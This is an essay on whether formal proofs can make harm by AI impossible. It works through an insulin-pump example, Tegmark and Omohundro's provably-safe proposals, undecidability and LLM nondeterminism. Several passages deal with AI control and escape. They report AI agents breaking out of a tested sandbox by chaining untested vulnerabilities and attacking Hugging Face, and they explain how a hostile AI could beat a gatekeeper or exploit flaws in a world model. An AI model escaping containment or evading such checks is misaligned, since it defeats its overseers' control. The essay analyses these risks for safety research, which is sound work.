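# Whether deterministic execution and formal verification can make harm by AI systems mathematically impossible

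## What a safety proof says and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property for every input the proof's assumptions allow. A computer usually checks the proof. Chip makers use the method routinely, and programmers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Some researchers and companies now want to surround AI systems with verified software. A few go further and claim that this would make harm by the AI mathematically impossible.

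The best-known advocates, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark described the aim as "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". The company Dweve uses similar language in its sales material. In a blog post about insulin dosing, it calculates that with an error rate of 0.03%, seven million diabetics taking four doses a day would receive 8,400 wrong doses daily. It promises that a proved dose limit makes a violation "mathematically impossible".

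Proof is appealing because a test covers only one input, and even after fifty million passed tests the next input could fail. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues in terms of logic that an attacker needs a single input that works, while a defender needs a statement about all inputs, which no finite list of tests can supply. Its example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment in which it was running agents built on an unreleased model. The agents got out by chaining vulnerabilities that no test had covered, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, values proof because it removes whole classes of vulnerability at once, but concedes that proof cannot remove every risk.

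### The form of the theorem

Take an invented insulin pump. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much of it can kill. A sensor reports the patient's sugar in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), someone or something requests a dose, and the pump's software allows the dose only if

reading − 50 × dose ≥ 70.

The 50 is the drop doctors expect from one unit of insulin in this patient, and 70 is the lowest reading allowed. A reading of 180 permits 2 units, because the predicted reading is 80.

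The software is a set of instructions that turns inputs (here the reading and the request) into an action. Its state is whatever it has stored at a given moment. The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must never do, in this case that no dose may take the patient's sugar below 70. An assumption is a statement about inputs, hardware or surroundings that the proof takes as given. This proof needs at least four assumptions: the reading equals the true sugar, one unit lowers it by 50, no earlier insulin is still waiting to act, and nothing else (exercise, say) lowers the sugar. The proof then takes one line, because the sugar after the dose is reading − 50 × dose, and the rule refuses every dose for which that number is under 70.

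Write A(x) for the assumptions about an input x and S for the specification. The general theorem is then:

For every input x, if A(x) holds, the program's behaviour on x satisfies S.

Testing can never establish the "for every" part of the theorem. The "if" is just as important, because when A(x) is false the theorem remains true but gives no information about what the pump will do. The theorem also gives no information about harms that S leaves out, such as an infection where the needle enters the skin.

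Engineers often divide the same material differently. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verification tool as taking a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. The tool reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, typically gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. For the pump, the system is the dosing rule, the environment is the sensor and the patient's body, and the property is the floor of 70. AI safety researchers use the term "world model" for a mathematical description of how a system's surroundings respond to its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says that even a proof that the probability of failure is 0 holds "relative to the world model".

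A safety proof can assume much of what is hard to achieve. *Governable AI* (2025) puts a rule-enforcing module between an AI and the equipment it commands, and offers a formal proof that under the paper's premises "this mechanism cannot be broken by AI". One premise is that there is a rule that makes every command acceptable in every state. For most real equipment, finding that rule is the hard part. Another premise is that two different inputs never produce the same hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Real hash functions with fixed-length outputs must have such collisions, since there are more possible inputs than outputs, and cryptographers rely only on collisions being too hard to find. Taken literally, the theorem therefore applies to no real machine, though a version with a weaker premise might.

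### Breaking one premise at a time

Suppose the patient's blood sugar is 150 but the pump's sensor reads 180. The rule then allows 2 units of insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls to 50.

If the sensor is perfect but the patient's sugar falls by 70 per unit, the same 2 units take it from 180 down to 40. The sensor and patient could also both be as assumed, but a request for one more unit could arrive before the first dose shows in the reading. The reading would still be 180, so the rule would predict 130 and allow the unit. The three units together would bring the patient's sugar down to 30.

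In each of these cases, the program carries out the proved rule and the proof stays correct. The error was in a belief about a sensor, a body or a delay, and checking the code more carefully would not have revealed it. Kang and Kim make the same point about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's testers modelled the package registry, a service from which the agents could download software, as a channel for fetching packages, but the real registry could also be made to send requests of its own. A proof about the modelled environment would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

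Seshia and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions while the system runs. A pump could carry a second sensor and withhold the dose when the two readings differ. This works less well for insulin sensitivity, which can be observed only after the dose has acted.

### A safer rule and its price

The other response is to assume less. Let the sensor be wrong by up to 30 points (a sensor error bound), let one unit lower the sugar by anything up to 70, and keep for now the requirement that no earlier dose is pending. The true sugar is then at least reading − 30, and a dose takes away at most 70 × dose, so the new rule is

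reading − 30 − 70 × dose ≥ 70.

At a reading of 180, this permits at most 80/70, or about 1.14 units. In the worst case the assumptions allow, with a true sugar of 150 and a sensitivity of 70, the patient's sugar falls to just above 70.

The drawback is that the new rule is more cautious. The old rule permitted up to 2.2 units at that reading, roughly twice the new maximum, and nobody with a reading of 100 or less now gets any insulin. If a patient's sensor is accurate and their sensitivity really is 50, the new rule brings their reading down to 123, whereas 2 units would have brought it down to 80. Cars have this problem on a larger scale. Seshia and colleagues point out that a model of rush-hour traffic broad enough to be safe is likely to include so many situations that never happen that the verifier produces mostly false alarms.

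The pending dose needs a different repair, because the rule has no memory. Let the pump's state include the insulin that it has delivered and that has not yet acted, and count that too:

reading − 30 − 70 × (pending + dose) ≥ 70.

With 1 unit pending and the reading still at 180, the pump can add only 0.14. The proof now has to cover any sequence of doses, however long. It does this with an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no step destroys. Here the invariant is

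true sugar − 70 × pending ≥ 70.

The invariant holds at the start if the patient begins at 70 or above with nothing pending. A new dose cannot break it, because the rule allows a dose only after checking the same inequality with 30 points set aside for the sensor. Insulin taking effect cannot break it either, because the sugar falls by at most 70 per unit while the pending term shrinks by exactly 70 per unit. Because the pending amount is never negative, the invariant keeps the sugar at 70 or above. Kang and Kim describe this as the usual form of a safety proof. Each part concerns a single state or step, so a finite argument can cover infinitely many runs.

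The repair adds the assumption that the pump knows how much of the insulin has acted so far. Late information is also a practical problem for AI agents. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) had to extend deterministic shields, programs that stop an agent from taking unsafe actions, to handle delayed observations.

### What the specification leaves out

A pump that never delivers insulin satisfies the specification, because it gives no dose that could take blood sugar below 70. But a patient whose body makes no insulin would die relying on it.

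Gopinath (2026) makes the general point in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that an upper limit on behaviour, taken alone, "admits a system that refuses every useful task". A specification therefore also needs a lower limit, a set of behaviours that the system must remain able to produce. The two limits can conflict. If doctors insist on at least 1.5 units at a reading of 180, no program can meet both that requirement and the 1.14-unit maximum. Mathematics can reveal this conflict, but people have to decide whether to give up a safety margin or a treatment goal.

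The specification gap is the difference between what a specification forbids and what people would count as harm. Engineers separate verification from validation because of this gap. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sums up verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validation, which it calls validity, as "Did I build the right system?" In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can comply fully by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again, indefinitely. The paper, which Tegmark co-wrote years before the talk about the laws of physics, also states that nobody can verify the specification itself in the same way, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to prove it against.

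The gap also appears in real software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software and proved it with GNATprove, which discharged 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements it must establish. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. Every obligation still passed, and apparently the opening handshake did too. The error showed up only when the first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, failed. The SSH proofs ruled out run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads, on every input, but they did not cover whether the session keys were correct.

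As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the risk shifts to the specifications. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for other software and write many of the specifications themselves. It concludes that after machines have checked the code, the proofs and the solvers, "the specifications carry the weight".

### The trusted base, and why repeatable is not the same as right

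Verification relates a model of the device to a model of its designers' intentions, a point the computer scientist Avra Cohn made and *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) repeats. The physical device is not part of the mathematics. The trusted base is everything unproved that must work correctly for the proof to apply, such as the compiler, the runtime and the chip. Philipp lists an unverified compiler, a source of random numbers and the code that handles network connections.

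Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, recalls a compiler described by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. The compiler plants a back door in Unix and plants the code that does this in new copies of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. Even a flawless proof about the source code would not rule out the back door. A cosmic ray can also flip a bit in memory, so Omohundro accepts that engineers can constrain a digital model exactly, but a physical system only with some probability.

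The trusted base also includes the proof checker, the small program that accepts or rejects a formal proof step by step. Tegmark mentions one that is 350 lines of Python, and stresses that checking a proof is far easier than finding it, so people can use a proof written by an AI they do not trust. The checking method has to be sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true given the assumptions, but real proof checkers have had errors.

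Deterministic execution is a separate property, which a program has if the same input and starting state always give the same output. Engineers like it because they can replay and study failures. But a deterministic pump whose sensor reads 30 too high gives the same overdose every time, and a language model made to repeat its answers will repeat the wrong ones too. A safety proof also does not need the surroundings to be deterministic. The proof of the repaired rule, for example, holds for any patient sensitivity up to 70. *Determinism* (Lee, 2021) adds that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems. The dosing rule is deterministic on paper, but whether the device on the patient's belt behaves that way depends on its hardware.

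### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the pump does harm the patient. Had the assumptions held, had the specification covered that harm, and had the trusted base worked, the theorem would have excluded it. At least one of those conditions must therefore have failed, which gives a bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption is false) + P(the specification misses the harm) + P(the trusted base fails).

The bound holds even if the failures share causes, because the probability that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their individual probabilities.

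In an invented example, a single dose carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that an assumption is false, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the specification misses a harm, and a 1 in a billion chance that the trusted base fails. These add up to about 1.1 in 1,000. Making the trusted base a thousand times more reliable changes only the ninth decimal place of the total, while halving the chance of a false assumption cuts the total nearly in half. The sum is always between one and three times its largest term, so work on the smaller terms is mostly wasted until the largest comes down.

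Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general argument about scientific reports that call a catastrophe extremely unlikely. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

A claim of complete impossibility makes the first product zero but does not change the second, which is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. In their example, a report puts the odds of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in that case, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

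Any safety argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, though nothing removes it. For the pump, that argument could rest on a low-sugar alarm with its own sensor. Calculations of this doubt can also be too pessimistic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a related method called the "sum of doubts" and warns that the simplifying assumptions behind such methods may themselves produce low confidence figures.

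The pump is an easy case in one respect, because its sensor has no intent to cause harm. Omohundro, an advocate of proof, warned that a system motivated to break its constraints would seek out and exploit states that the model describes badly. Engineers cannot measure the chance of a false assumption in advance as a fixed rate for such a system, so the first term of the bound is much harder to estimate.

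### What the halting problem rules out

A more sweeping objection is that safety proofs for AI are mathematically impossible. It starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable: no procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on which inputs a program accepts (Grinnell College, *Rice's Theorem*, 2022). *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial alignment requirement.

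An insulin pump's program could run some long computation and, if the computation ever finishes, deliver ten units of insulin. The program is dangerous exactly when the computation finishes. A method that sorted all pump programs into safe and dangerous would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a similar program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

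All of this concerns a single method for all programs. It does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The dosing rule is a subtraction and a comparison, and its proof took only one line. Kang and Kim call the sweeping objection a misreading and conclude from the theorem that engineers should build a system so that its safety has a proof before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards. Melo and colleagues likewise hold that people can construct an endless list of provably aligned systems. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that the programs anyone cares about are not arbitrary.

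Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, far too many to check one by one, so a defender still needs a proof that avoids doing so.

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI submits and decides whether it may run, and proves that any rulebook that never passes an unsafe program must also fail to certify some safe ones. The gatekeeper can still work if there is a checkable list that contains every program it has to admit and none that it has to refuse. Programs that are hard to judge rarely arise by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and a test run of 128 steps caught every violation that the experiment could identify. But such programs are easy to write on purpose. For every gatekeeper that used less than the full time limit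 on its check, Pérez-Acle generated a program that obtained the gatekeeper's verdict and then did the opposite.

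## The proposal to make harm by AI physically impossible

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper must determine whether somebody else's program is safe, which is hard. *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, gives that task to whoever supplies the program. Powerful hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof of safety, which the hardware would only have to check. Safe programs without a proof would not run either. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, and write that provable safety is worth "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly a great deal of money.

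The proposal grew out of doubts about alignment training, which adjusts an AI model so that its behaviour fits human preferences better. Tegmark and Omohundro consider such training valuable but inadequate, because an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails and anyone can retrain a freely downloadable model to do harm. An AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so Tegmark and Omohundro want to build barriers into the devices that act, such as chips, drones and laboratory machines.

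### Compliant hardware, proof-carrying code and provable contracts

The paper's broadest term is *provably compliant system*, meaning any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. The physical kind is *provably compliant hardware*, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, or a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that will not run unproved software.

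The software for such a chip would be *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy the specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed this in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from treating text as a number, for example. Tegmark and Omohundro think that AI can extend it to much harder properties, because AI can find proofs that are too complex for people.

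A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks an action against a specification before the action happens. It generalises blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that move digital money when set conditions are met. In the insulin pump, a provable contract could be a chip between the dosing computer and the motor. The computer would send the chip each dose with a proof that it obeys the dosing rule, and the chip would power the motor only if the proof was valid. People mostly keep ordinary contracts because a court might punish them otherwise, but with a provable contract, according to the paper, "it is provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract".

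Somebody has to be able to change the rules, for instance when doctors revise the dosing limit, but whoever can change them can also remove the protection. To address this, the paper proposes a *provable meta-contract*, which controls how people create and update other contracts. It might set a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law. The paper suggests that at the highest level it might encode basic human values, but those are far harder to write down than a voting procedure.

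Attackers can also physically open a device. The paper proposes that devices erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, so that a captured device can no longer pass as genuine. It acknowledges that this gives vandals a new way to disable a device, by triggering its tamper sensors.

Several of the proposed uses need no definition of harm. Regulators could require AI chips that work only in certain places, or that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. If regulators stopped issuing tokens, every AI system that depended on them would shut down.

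### Why nobody would have to trust the AI

The central argument starts from two limits on any AI, however intelligent. It cannot prove a false statement and, as Tegmark put it in the 2023 talk, "it can never violate the laws of physics". If a particular harm would require doing either, more intelligence does not help the attacker.

The argument then relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one can take an enormous number of attempts. Checking a proof in Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes time proportional to the proof's length. The search needs far fewer attempts if an AI can split a proof into parts. If each half has 2ⁿ candidates, searching the halves separately takes at most 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ attempts, while searching for both at once takes up to 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million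 attempts instead of a trillion.

So an untrusted AI can supply both the design and its proof. People control the specification and the checker, and they don't need to understand the design or the proof. If the AI hides a back door that breaks the specification, no valid proof exists and the hardware won't run the program. Apart from the risk of a faulty checker, this part of the argument is sound, because a program with a valid proof meets the specification whatever the AI's motives.

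The step from there to physical impossibility is weaker. *Provably safe systems* compares the rules of compliant hardware to laws of nature. A program can't make its chip run forbidden code, much as a creature inside a computer simulation can't break the simulation's speed limit. But people outside the simulation can change the speed limit, and people outside the chip can drill into it. The laws of physics prevent a chip from running unproved code only if the chip matches its design and nobody has altered it, so the guarantee depends on the same condition as the pump's.

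Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that these pieces are missing. Their list of 13 challenge problems includes a formal framework for compliant hardware, a formal model of tampering, and sensors whose readings come with a proof. They also call for chips that inspectors can search for hidden flaws, and cite a known attack in which a tiny extra capacitor gains a little charge each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door.

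Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone can verify the inner workings of a large neural network, so they would use networks to discover algorithms and then deploy ordinary, verified code that does the same work. In the 2023 talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration. A network learned to add binary numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into a Python program, and a verification system called Dafny proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

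In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI given only a specification could produce verified code in 82% of attempts in Dafny and 27% in Lean, a proof language popular with mathematicians. Whether the method can replace a whole advanced AI depends on his conjecture that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of what they know into code. He compared cats, which can't code, with people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know. If advanced networks can also convert only a modest fraction, the verified replacement will be weaker than the network, and companies will be tempted to deploy the network instead.

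### Is a system without a proof always breakable?

The paper's full title calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). It bases this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. The paper argues that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof must have some way to fail, which a powerful hostile AI may find.

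This is correct for a fully described finite machine, and showing it doesn't require Gödel. An engineer could in principle follow the machine through every state it can reach. If none is dangerous, the list of states is a proof of safety, and if one is, the engineer has found a flaw. But the list may be too long for any computer to write down. In that case, neither the defender nor the attacker can infer from the lack of a known proof whether a flaw exists.

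The inference fails for a physical device. Suppose the designers of the insulin pump drop the assumption that exercise never lowers the patient's sugar. They can then no longer prove the pump safe, because the remaining assumptions allow for a patient who takes insulin and goes running. A patient who never runs is still safe. The proof is missing because some situation compatible with the assumptions is dangerous, but that situation may never occur. A proof is still worth having if an attacker could bring that situation about, but that supports a weaker claim than "the only path".

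### A DNA synthesizer that refuses a list

The paper's main example of catastrophe is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus and has a laboratory make the DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proved barrier at every stage, including DNA synthesis machines that "would not operate without a proof of safety". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which they co-wrote with a larger group the following year, describes a more modest barrier, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens".

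The modest version is easy to state precisely. Let L be a fixed list of forbidden sequences. The property to prove is:

For every requested sequence x, if the machine makes x, then x is not on L.

Comparing a sequence with a list is an ordinary computation, and programmers could plausibly prove this property of the machine's software today. But people want the machine to make nothing harmful, and the proved property guarantees that only if L contains every harmful sequence. Whether L does is a question about biology, so no proof about the machine can answer it.

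The same 2024 paper also describes a more ambitious screening system. It would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to reject any sequence that people could use to make something harmful and accept the ones that help people. The debate often repeats itself partly because critics attack this proposal and defenders answer that they only meant the list. Both the list and the ambitious system have been published, and the 2023 paper calls for biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans", so the critics are addressing something that was proposed.

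Omohundro has since suggested reversing the list, so that the machine makes only sequences that a governing body has approved with a cryptographic signature. This would also block dangerous sequences that nobody had thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this kind of specification "conservative", meaning that meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Researchers with harmless requests would have to wait for approval. The proof would also assume that the governing body judges correctly and that nobody steals its signing key.

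### No equations for a body

Critics of the ambitious version objected in 2024 that proofs need complete rules and that biology doesn't have them. They saw no way to predict exactly what an unfamiliar virus would do to a person except by simulating the virus and the body together, possibly over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one extremely simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

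Even with perfect rules, the simulation would need data on the body's starting state. In 2024, scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain in detail, and the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, a map of one person's whole brain would take over a trillion gigabytes.

Existing machines also give little reason to expect such proofs. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in its landing software. They didn't try to prove that the spacecraft would land, since that also depended on parachutes, engines and the Martian atmosphere. Drones don't come with proofs that they can't crash, although such a proof would be very valuable to the manufacturer. If a company sold a formally verified DNA synthesizer, the buyer would have no simple way to tell whether the machine they received matched the one described in the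 proof.

Omohundro agreed with most of these points but concluded that engineers don't need to verify existing machines, because they can design new ones so that a proof is possible. This is also Omohundro's answer to the halting problem, and it is a good one for software. It works less well for biology, because people can't redesign the patient the way they can redesign the synthesizer.

Another reply is that the fundamental physics of everyday life is known. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* holds that current theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those domains. But knowing the laws that govern every atom in a virus isn't enough to tell whether the virus is dangerous, and the paper concedes that deriving and checking models from physical theories would take immense computation.

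Omohundro's best technical point is that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving with speed v. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy E is constant and neither of its terms can be negative, so ½kx² can never exceed E, and the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This bound is an invariant, like the one for the pump. The proof relies on a simple quantity that stays constant. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for an infected person, and there may not be one.

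### Bridges and hostile designers

Omohundro also pointed out that engineers build millions of reliable bridges without simulating every atom. They use equations, tables of material strengths and design rules, and they know when these apply. Programmers could translate the rules into a proof language such as Lean. An AI that designed a bridge could then attach a proof that the design follows every rule, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or the company behind it.

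Design rules for bridges work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule and collapses anyway. Omohundro accepted this and concluded that the models need to go deeper. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), he gave the example of steel beams. Mechanical engineers have good models of how beams bend, but an attacker who interferes with the beams' manufacture can make those models false. A formal model therefore has to cover the ways somebody could break its assumptions. Each addition makes the model larger, and it's hard to know when to stop. Omohundro holds that any formal security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, that class would be every attacker limited only by the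 laws of physics.

The same discussion considered how much computation such proofs would require. Omohundro proposed bounding a system's behaviour with intervals that are certain to contain the true values. He used the function x − x to show that simple interval arithmetic can give bounds that are much too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method treats the two copies of x as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. In a large neural network, such errors accumulate until the bounds are too wide to be informative. Better methods track how the values depend on each other, but a critic pointed out that tracking every dependence takes exponential time.

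Omohundro's solution was to leave the network as it is and require it to produce a simpler program with a proof. An AI that couldn't do this would not be allowed to act in a dangerous setting. The critic thought this rule would make anyone who followed it hopelessly uncompetitive. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to make the rule universal by legally requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to refuse unproved code. The proposal therefore needs a worldwide political agreement as well as the mathematics.

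### AI that writes proofs, and a bet about a lock

The last reply was that AI would soon write the proofs. Engineers rarely use formal methods because proofs are slow and expensive to write, but Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years. AI has since surpassed that level. In their optimistic scenario, groups would also adapt an AI model in 2025 to rewrite the world's software with proofs, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. That part has gone less well, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 still found many vulnerabilities.

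One of the suggested projects was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called this a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it wouldn't exist by the end of 2026. Supporters needed a verified design and at least three physical copies by then, and experts would then have a year to try to pick them. Omohundro declined to bet, saying that the post was about which projects should happen and did not predict that they would. The supporter who took the bet later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

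This is evidence that few people are trying, and it doesn't show that the lock is impossible. But it does suggest that a shortage of proofs was never the only obstacle. Before proving anything, the designers would have to define what counts as picking the lock. One participant asked about an electronic key that uses pressure sensors to guide itself into the lock and adjusts its own shape. Omohundro sensibly suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that the accessible part contains no information about the right key. The designers would still need a physical model accurate enough to show that no information leaks out, and a lock is much simpler than a drone or a DNA synthesizer.

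### Proving that a program harms nothing else

Software seems easier because its whole environment consists of exact instructions, but supporters of proof-carrying code raised a difficulty here too. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions. With enough work, the programmer could prove that the program does exactly what its specification says. All of these proofs are about the program itself.

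Suppose an old database server on the internet has an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests would trigger. Proving that the program will never send that series requires a description of the server, including the bug, and of every other system the program might reach. A program with no outside connections would avoid this problem but be useless for most purposes. Harm to living things is even harder to rule out, because in that case the instructions are unknown.

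Omohundro's answer is to protect the targets. If people can prove that no series of requests can make a server misbehave, they don't need to prove anything about the programs that contact it. This plan is much more practical, and Omohundro has described the immediate aim as infrastructure that AI cannot successfully attack. But it protects only the systems that people have rebuilt. An AI could attack the others or build its own equipment in secret. Omohundro conceded that hidden AIs could be a huge problem, and said that the safe end states would need every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

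Hatfield-Dodds objected that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, and challenged anyone who disagreed to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that harm cannot be completely specified. Chemotherapy can be harmful or beneficial depending on the patient, and a robot can follow every rule about physical injury while causing psychological harm that the rules don't cover. Others have made similar arguments, but Young offers a mathematical theorem.

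The theorem uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let O be the true label of a situation, harmful or harmless, and let p be the probability that it is harmful. The entropy of the label is

H(O) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If half of all situations are harmful, this is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Let S be what the specification tells us about the situation (Young writes I for this). The mutual information I(O; S) is the amount of uncertainty about O that S removes. It can never exceed H(O), and it equals H(O) exactly when S settles the true label every time. Young's theorem is that equality never happens if harm is defined outside the specification:

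I(O; S) < H(O).

Young argues in the proof that O contains information that S lacks, because O is external. If the two quantities were equal, S would determine O completely, which would contradict this.

The theorem depends on what "external" means. In the ordinary sense, it means that somebody other than the specification's author decides what counts as harm. But if a health agency publishes a list of forbidden sequences and a programmer loads the whole list into a synthesizer, the specification gives the right answer about every sequence, and I(O; S) = H(O). To exclude this case, "external" has to mean that O contains information missing from S, and then the theorem assumes its conclusion. Young acknowledges that critics could challenge the paper's assumptions about external reference.

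Young also proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more dangerous systems. But a cautious specification can have a low ratio even if it prevents all harm. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of request, one of them harmful, and a machine refuses the harmful kind and one harmless kind, so it never carries out a harmful request. H(O) is about 0.81 bits. An allowed request is certainly harmless, but a refused one is equally likely to be either, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits. The specification therefore removes only 0.31 bits, and the ratio is 0.38. The measure also fails if every answer of a perfect specification is reversed. The machine then carries out every harmful request and refuses the rest, but the ratio is still 1 because the answers remain perfectly informative.

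Young is on firmer ground about the meaning of words. The paper defines the semantic entropy of a concept c as

H(S_c) = −Σ P_c(m) log P_c(m),

where m runs over the possible meanings and P_c(m) is the weight that people give to each. If half of a hospital's staff think that minimising harm means saving the worst-injured patient, and half think it means treating five patients with moderate injuries, the semantic entropy is 1 bit. A proof can't settle that disagreement. It can only show that a machine follows whichever rule the hospital chooses.

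That is a serious problem for a meta-contract that encodes basic human values, and for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, but it barely affects the narrow synthesizer. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. A list of sequences is easier still to specify, because everyone can agree on whether a sequence is on it. People may still disagree about what belongs on the list, but they can argue about that before anyone builds the machine.

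## Making a language model give the same output every time

A program that compares DNA sequences with a list gives the same result every time it checks the same sequence. In practice, most language models can give different answers to the same question, even if the operator has switched off random sampling.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server then picks one, usually at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Operators can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called the temperature to 0, which makes the server always pick the token with the highest score. Even then, the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because the scores vary slightly from run to run.

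### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most of this arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, and the last 3.4 is lost. The result of a longer sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, even with the 16 or so digits that computers commonly use:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

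In the top line, 10²⁰ is so large that adding 0.1 doesn't change it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a more extreme example. The company's engineers took eight numbers that add up to zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary because a server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and the GPU's software divides up the work differently depending on how large the batch is. Many people had blamed the variation on the way GPUs run thousands of calculations at once, thinking that partial results were added in whatever order they finished. But when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

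*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the GPU has only this request, it has processors to spare, so one computes a + b while another computes c + d, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor adds up whole requests from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. With the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 0.1, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 0.1, while the true sum is 0.2.

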